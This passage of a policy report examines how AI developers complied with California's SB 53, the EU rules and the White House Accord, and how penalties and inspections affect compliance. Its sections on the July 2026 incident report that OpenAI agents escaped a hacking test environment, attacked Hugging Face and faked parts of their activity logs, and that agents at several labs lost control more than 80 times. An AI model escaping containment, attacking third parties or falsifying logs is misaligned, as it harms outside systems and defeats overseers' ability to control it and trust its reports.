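The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled mainly by Stanford researchers, covers a wider range of disclosures. Its 100 indicators cover topics from training data and computing power to risks and how a model is used in society. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the third edition, in December 2025.

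Part of this swing comes from changes in the index's method. For the second edition, the researchers invited developers to submit reports, and many disclosed information that had not been public. For the third, they changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The fall is therefore weak evidence of how much any one company's openness declined. The fall also came before SB 53 took effect, and much of a company's score depends on subjects, such as training data, that SB 53 does not cover.

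The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published editions of its index before and after SB 53 took effect. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the earlier edition on 2 December 2025. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff collect public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then grade the companies, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

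| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Grades did not generally rise after SB 53 took effect. Among the five American companies, Meta's grade rose, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and OpenAI's and xAI's fell. OpenAI's drop means almost nothing because it missed a C+ by 0.02 points on the institute's scale. xAI's drop was larger, but for the first time xAI did not answer the survey, so the graders had less information.

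The two editions are also not fully comparable, because the July edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and an expert joined the panel. These changes could have hidden a modest improvement caused by the law.

The index also partly measures whether companies agree and cooperate with the institute. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, whereas most of the higher-ranked companies mainly keep theirs closed, but this difference does not explain why a company would have no full framework.

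The Future of Life Institute's framework grades broadly agree with SaferAI's scores, but they are not independent confirmation because SaferAI supplied the institute with its indicators and underlying evidence. The institute's own panel did the grading. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

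### Documents from before and after the laws

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for the new laws, according to TensorFeed, a minor AI news site. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework.

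TensorFeed is a weak source. The date it gives for OpenAI is puzzling because SB 53 had required a published framework since January, though OpenAI may have relied on its Preparedness Framework in the meantime.

There is less evidence about the reports developers publish when they release a model. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi mentions a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

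| Developer | Framework before 1 January 2026 | New or changed in 2026 | Report with latest major release | Source for 2025–26 changes and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy; Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 | Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Unconfirmed for Claude Fable 5.2 | TensorFeed; Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | System card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | TensorFeed; Zvi |
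| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Fuller framework, though some of the additions may date from 2025 | Unconfirmed for Neon | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Fuller framework, with more detail on identifying risks | Unconfirmed | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Updated framework | Unconfirmed | Future of Life Institute |

A company marked "unconfirmed" may still have published a report. Even if every company in the table had published one, that would show little about the law's effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing similar documents in 2023. SB 53 explicitly allows a developer to put the required information in a system card.

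All five companies had frameworks before SB 53 took effect. They all appear to comply with the law's duty to publish one, but the law had almost no effect on whether they have one. Any larger effect has to come from what the frameworks contain or how the companies follow them.

The Future of Life Institute found that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. xAI has no procedure linking its risk thresholds to its deployment decisions, and a company could follow a framework of that kind and still release a model that had crossed a threshold.

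### How much of the change the laws caused

The compliance documents are the clearest effect of the laws, since Anthropic and OpenAI are very unlikely to have written them otherwise. They are weaker evidence that either company changed its testing or security, because a company can write such a document by describing what it was already doing.

SB 53 left no similar firms uncovered to serve as a control group. A partial substitute is to compare, within each company, the practices the law requires with those it does not. Frameworks became more detailed at about the time that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development, which no state law requires. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.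 The contrast is consistent with the laws supporting the practices they cover. But adding detail to a framework takes little effort, while pausing could make a company lose its lead, so companies might have behaved the same way without any law.

Some of the new content may also predate SB 53. The institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and internal use. These additions closely resemble changes the company announced in September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed the bill. The EU's Code of Practice had been public since July, so European rules could have influenced the additions, as could the company's own research.

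The effect of California's law is generally hard to separate from that of the EU's rules, since a company would naturally prepare for both together. Anthropic's document is clearly a response to SB 53. If TensorFeed has the date right, OpenAI's document came four months after California's requirement took effect and three months before the EU could start enforcing its own.

The security of model weights is a better test of whether the law changed disclosure, because companies had disclosed so little about it. Eleven of the sixteen companies in the White House study scored zero for what they had published on it, and SB 53 requires every large developer's framework to cover it. Yet in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still could not assess how much companies invested in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclosed it. Companies may have improved their security without saying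 so, and SB 53 lets them redact sensitive details, but the law seems to have changed little that the public can see.

The federal government also put direct pressure on companies in 2026. In June, days after Anthropic released its new model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July. Neither episode depended on SB 53. A company that saw a rival's product suspended would have had good reason to arrange more outside testing, whatever California required.

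Public incidents added to the pressure. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, and in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not release it publicly, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. Rivals' conduct was changing as well. By the end of the year OpenAI was allowing some form of embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described steps that his company was taking on its own, as Zvi, in *AI #197*, noted. (Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company.)

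The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the order against Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face, so those events cannot explain the fuller frameworks it recorded. Preparation for the laws is a plausible cause. The incidents and federal pressure seem at least as likely as SB 53 to explain the changes in testing and outside access later in the year.

SB 53's 15-day reporting rule evidently did not lead companies to inform the public promptly about incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases of agents breaking out, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. This does not establish that anyone broke the rule, because some cases may fall outside its definition of a critical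 safety incident and the reports that California receives are confidential.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

Developers have continued to make pledges since the laws arrived. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

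- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

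Most of the follow-up so far has been organisational. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. At a meeting on 12 November, its vice-chair discussed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents.

On 3 December officials met the signatories, including SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, and the White House announced the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By that date, each is also to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. At the time of the announcement,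 the accord therefore had no record of compliance to measure.

The deadlines make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments. In January 2027 anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, but finding out whether the audit is any good will be harder. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, and the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges let the public verify what companies did, for instance with a report six months after signing.

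The accord will also make it harder to assess the Illinois law, which requires a yearly third-party audit from 2028. If the signatories hire auditors by the end of 2026, they may already be doing much of what Illinois requires when the audit requirement begins, and the law will appear to have added little. But some may be hiring auditors now partly because they know Illinois will soon require it.

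## Detection, penalties and the decision to comply

Whether a company hires an auditor or delays a model depends partly on what it expects to lose if it doesn't. Gary Becker made this idea into a standard economic model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Applied to a rule, the model predicts that a firm that only counts costs complies when

c ≤ p(F + L)

where c is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that an authority catches and sanctions the firm, F is the penalty, and L is whatever else the firm then loses, such as customers or private lawsuits.

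### Putting numbers into the condition

Suppose a company has promised to finish a safety test before it releases a model, and the delay would cost it $50 million. If the chance of a sanction is 10%, complying makes financial sense only if a sanction would cost the company at least $500 million. With a penalty of $1 million, other losses would have to make up the remaining $499 million. Better detection alone would not fix this, because even a certain fine of $1 million is cheaper than the delay.

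A fine of 3% of turnover changes the result. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the fine would be $1.2 billion, and its expected cost would be $120 million at the same 10% chance of a sanction. The company would comply even if it expected no other losses, and would keep complying until the chance of a sanction fell below about 4%.

Some duties cost much less than a delayed release, and some are much easier to check. The figures below are also invented.

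| Duty | Cost of complying | Chance of a sanction | Other losses needed if the fine is $1 million | Expected fine at 3% of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | $0.5 million | 90% | None | $1,080 million |
| Run a promised test | $5 million | 5% | $99 million | $60 million |
| Delay a release to finish a test | $50 million | 10% | $499 million | $120 million |

A small fine is enough to make firms comply with a rule when compliance costs little and anyone can check it. The record under SB 53 fits this, since all five large American developers have published frameworks, though they already had them before the law.

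The chance p combines d, the chance that someone discovers the violation, with s, the chance that an authority then imposes a sanction. Customers, staff and investors can react to a discovery without waiting for the authority, so the condition becomes c ≤ d(sF + L). With d at 50% and s at 20%, the chance of a sanction is still 10%, but the other losses needed to justify the $50 million delay fall from $499 million to $99.8 million. Bad publicity can therefore provide much of the deterrence under a law with small fines, but only if somebody discovers the violation.

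The decision to comply depends on how likely managers think a sanction is, so a firm that overestimates the chance will comply more than it would if it knew the true figure. The fines in the table are maximums, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 scales penalties to the severity of the offence.

### Why firms comply more than the fines predict

Firms often comply even when the expected fine is far below the cost of compliance. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, whose *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) described it in American pollution control. Regulators rarely inspected most polluters and rarely fined the violators they found, yet people in the field thought that most firms complied most of the time.

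Harrington's own explanation was that regulators treat firms differently according to their records. Suppose a regulator seldom inspects firms with clean records but puts any violator on a watch list, where it inspects often and fines every violation. A firm on the list that faces an expected fine of $500,000 a year may spend more than that on compliance, because compliance also gets it off the list. But the firm may violate the rule again once it is off the list, so the model explains partial compliance better than near-universal compliance.

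Another explanation is that a fine also deters other firms. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. They found that an additional fine reduced the violation rate across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined, apparently because they had concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. A first penalty under SB 53 could therefore improve compliance much more than its size suggests.

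Lawsuits and lost customers can add to the expected cost of breaking the rule, and firms may fear them more than the fine. Managers may also comply for reasons other than this cost, because they think the rule is fair or because their staff would object to breaking it.

Part of the paradox may also be an illusion. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian inspections in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation: Is There Really a Paradox?* (2006). Minor violations were common, but firms mostly complied when the regulator threatened them with harsh penalties, which is roughly what the simple model predicts. Estimates of high compliance can also rest on firms' own reports or on rules that cost little to follow.

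The paradox suggests that a $1 million penalty cap won't necessarily lead AI developers to ignore SB 53. It is less reassuring about costly duties that outsiders cannot observe. The polluters Harrington described faced at least occasional inspections, but SB 53 provides for none.

### Random safety inspections in California

The best evidence on what inspections do comes from workplace safety, because California's regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that the regulator had randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Because selection was random, the inspected workplaces were not systematically safer or more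 dangerous to begin with.

Injury claims fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of those claims fell by 26%. If employers had merely stopped reporting minor injuries, the number of claims should have fallen by more than their cost, so the larger fall in cost suggests that the workplaces became safer. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or firm survival, though a study of this size could have missed small effects.

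An inspection includes citations, possible fines, advice and the attention of a visiting official. The experiment measured their combined effect, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from fear of penalties. It also compared inspected workplaces with others that knew an inspector might come, so it did not measure any effect of that general threat. The sample consisted of single-site firms in dangerous industries, where an inspector can often see an unguarded machine and injuries are common enough to count.

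None of those conditions holds well for frontier AI. Catastrophes are too rare to serve as a measure of success, and a model may be hazardous in ways its own developer does not understand. A lottery among large developers would also measure little because there are so few of them. A regulator could instead pick claims at random from companies' transparency reports and check them against internal records. That would make any false claim more likely to be discovered without requiring the regulator to check every claim. SB 53 does not set up such a system.

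### SB 53's first year

California does not appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments in how it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the model the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Because SB 53 makes such safety commitments binding, the group was alleging a breach of the law.

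Outsiders can make such a claim when a company's own publications reveal the problem. Otherwise, enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, defends the law's reliance on companies' expertise but says that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

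At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local, a San Francisco news site). Starting in 2027, the state must publish yearly reports with anonymised totals of critical safety incidents and of reports from employees, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

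### Whether the July 2026 attack was reportable

The hearing concerned the July attack on Hugging Face, which tested SB 53's duty to report incidents. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. During the test, the models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

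The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an escape counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Nobody has reported either kind of harm from the attack.

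The closest fit is the clause on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the statute excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive. The clause also requires that the deception show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which may be a stronger reason for the office's conclusion.

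A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists changes that narrowed the reporting duty, by limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the deterrence condition, the chance of discovery was effectively 100% once Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced the attack, but the chance of a sanction for failing to report it was close to zero.

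OpenAI then asked California to tighten SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This amendment would extend the law to the circumstances of the July attack.

### California's suit against OpenAI

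California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It blames a company culture that put growth before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies.

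The suit alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce other statutes. SB 53 could still come into the case that way, but news reports on the suit do not mention it. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage of the complaint that gives its purpose as enforcing consumer protection laws and ending the nuisance.

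The allegations about misleading statements and internal policies involve duties similar to those in SB 53, whose maximum penalty per violation is 400 times that of the older laws Bonta used. He presumably chose the older laws for their other remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides for fines, whereas the state is asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

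The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 escapes counted as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. But the way a court counts violations can matter far more than the penalty for each one. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court counted each deceptive communication as a separate violation, at $1,250 each.

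OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs had found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. He cited the technical and independent reports the company had published and its stronger safeguards as examples, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

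Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes, but this does not answer the claim that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate. The complaint's most striking figure, that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, came from OpenAI, and it counts losses of control, not confirmed attacks. A rival that kept less detailed records, or disclosed less of them, would have given the state less evidence, which is a problem for any system that depends on companies' candour.

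Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this kind of incentive in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A firm that considers only money reports a violation if reporting costs no more than it expects to lose by staying silent. Suppose reporting an escape would cost a company $20 million in legal fees and lost business, and a company that stays silent has a 10% chance of being exposed and sanctioned. The company then reports only if exposure would cost it at least $200 million. A legislature can make reporting more likely by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, or by treating firms that report more leniently. SB 53's maximum penalty for an unreported incident is $1 million, so the law relies almost entirely on the other losses a company would suffer if exposed.

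The state also accuses OpenAI of concealment, saying it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the court agrees, the suit may encourage companies to cooperate with investigators, but if the case rests mainly on what OpenAI volunteered, other companies may decide to write less down.

### Enforcement in Europe and by the Federal Trade Commission

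The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the preceding year it had promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith if they did not implement every commitment at once. The AI Office does not appear to have fined any provider by early December. The absence of fines is weak evidence of leniency, because the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it.

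The Commission has better means of discovering violations than California does. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let it demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of a model, including through access to the source code, and it can fine a provider for refusing. These powers raise the chance of discovery only if the AI Office uses them. That chance matters as much in the deterrence condition as the size of the fine.

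In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can instead put the company under an order, after which each further violation can cost more than $50,000. As with Harrington's watch list, the first case matters mainly because it raises the penalty for later violations.

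### A regulator that can suspend operations

In the same month, California acted much faster against Waymo, a sister company of Google. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any Californian freeway, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). By contrast, the state sued OpenAI almost four months after the company disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face.

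The department could act within days because Waymo needs its permission to operate. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) explains that the department added a restriction to the company's deployment permit. The restriction stays, and Waymo loses business, until the company demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. In the suit against OpenAI, the burden of proof is on the state instead, and the company carries on in the meantime.

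The power to suspend also changes the deterrence condition, because the loss grows with the company's revenue. Suppose an AI model earns $30 million a day and a regulator could suspend it for 30 days. The company would lose $900 million if suspended, so a 10% chance of suspension means an expected loss of $90 million. That is more than the $50 million cost of the delayed release, even without a fine. The company can also shorten the suspension by fixing the fault, so it still has a reason to comply after being caught.

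Waymo stopped offering driverless freeway rides in all its other markets on the same day as California's ban, although the ban applied only in that state (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its software could presumably have made the same mistakes in Phoenix or Miami. Waymo also had a reputation to protect, and Lansing quotes the journalist Andrew Hawkins, who thinks the company feared for its planned expansion to London and Japan.

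The episode is not a clear success for the regulator. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and then resumed service, but the department found that these corrections had not worked. A suspension can also reduce safety. Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and if that holds on freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis are now at greater risk.

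A power to suspend AI models would still depend on someone discovering the problem. An AI agent's escape from a test may be visible only in its developer's logs, whereas anyone on the road can film a taxi in a construction zone. California also does not issue permits for frontier models, so it has none to restrict. In the laws on frontier AI, the closest equivalent to the Waymo order is the European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that the US federal government can halt a model quickly, though not for a breach of any testing or disclosure rule.

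## How firms interpret the rule and write their own standard

A penalty applies only if a firm has broken the rule, and firms often have a large say in what counts as breaking it. An employer in New York City mostly decides for itself whether the city's law on hiring algorithms covers its software. A large frontier developer in California writes the framework it must follow.

### Deciding whether the rule applies

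New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to score, rank or sort candidates for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

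The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool passes 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The women's ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, under a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply however low its ratio is, as long as it publishes the figure.

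The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The rules could therefore cover a tool at one company but not the same tool at another, where recruiters give its score less weight. Nobody outside a company can see how much weight its recruiters give a score.

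Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure compliance a few months after the law took effect. They trained 155 Cornell students to look for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask about any documents the students had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect other employers, such as those that hire warehouse staff.

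Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so uptake among covered firms may not be the 5% or so that these figures suggest. If no audit can be found on an employer's website, the employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may have hidden the audit deep in the site, or may be breaking the law. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers can send notices to candidates by post or email. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the firms that comply but not the firms that don't.

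The employers' replies show how much depends on their own reading of the law. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said it didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, didn't use them for jobs in New York City. The law apparently changed that company's conduct, though a search for published audits would find none from it.

The audits that employers published were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The employer didn't reply when the researchers asked about it, and may have removed the audit only because it had stopped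 using the tool.

Selective publication would make financial sense. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. In the deterrence condition, this raises the cost of complying, most of all for employers with the most biased tools. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but their data fit that explanation.

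A longer search found more audits but did not settle the question. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

They also found that missing data could reverse an audit's result. Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 50 applicants leave the question blank. If all 50 were women and the tool selected 10 of them, the true rate for women would be 55 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. The auditor also has discretion. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules don't settle how an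 auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### What the city did about it

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Routing calls correctly would help only a little, because candidates rarely know that a tool has screened them out or whether the law covers that tool.

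The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had published an audit, so neither review could have found employers that wrongly decided they weren't covered.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells help with these audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it has barely looked for any.

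SB 53's numerical thresholds give a frontier developer less room to argue that the law doesn't apply to it, but the developer is still the first to judge which incidents are reportable. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it acknowledged to investigators. The public can't tell whether OpenAI could lawfully leave the others undisclosed, just as it can't tell whether a missing bias audit is lawful.

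### Rules that require a plan

Once a firm accepts that SB 53 covers it, it writes the standard it must meet. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) is the classic account of this approach. A regulator can tell a factory to install a certain filter, limit what comes out of the chimney, or require the factory to study its own hazards and plan how to reduce them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the third option makes most sense where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the regulator can't easily measure the result. Under American food-safety rules, for example, a seafood processor has to identify where contamination could enter its production line, set limits at those points, monitor them, and keep records.

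Frontier AI fits the second condition very well, because nobody can measure the probability that a given model will contribute to a catastrophe. It fits the first less well, because a handful of large developers build broadly similar systems. Coglianese and Lazer also recognised that a firm knows its own operations better than any official does and may use that knowledge to write a plan that suits itself, so somebody still has to check the planning.

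Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) is the best-known test of whether planning rules work. Fourteen American states had required factories to write plans for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals. Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants to compare changes in those states with changes elsewhere. Releases fell by roughly 30% more where the state required a plan, and plants there were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out. Apparently, many managers acted once they had to look for savings.

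The gains did not clearly last. Bennear could detect a difference for about six years after a state adopted its law, but not beyond that. Plants may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them, planning may have become routine paperwork, or plants in other states may have caught up. SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework but does not require the safeguards to get stricter, so good results in the first few years would be weak evidence that the law will keep working over the next ten.

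The effect may also be smaller than it looks. States that passed planning laws may have been pressing factories in other ways, and the plants reported the figures themselves. Plants had to report a chemical only above a certain quantity, so a plant that fell just below the threshold would seem to have cut its releases to zero. Bennear later estimated that this threshold could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

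The finding also applies only partly to AI. A factory's plan may well pay for itself because wasting less solvent saves money, whereas a developer that discovers it needs another month of testing loses a month of sales. Planning could still help developers find cheap safeguards that nobody had thought of.

### When the plan becomes a symbol

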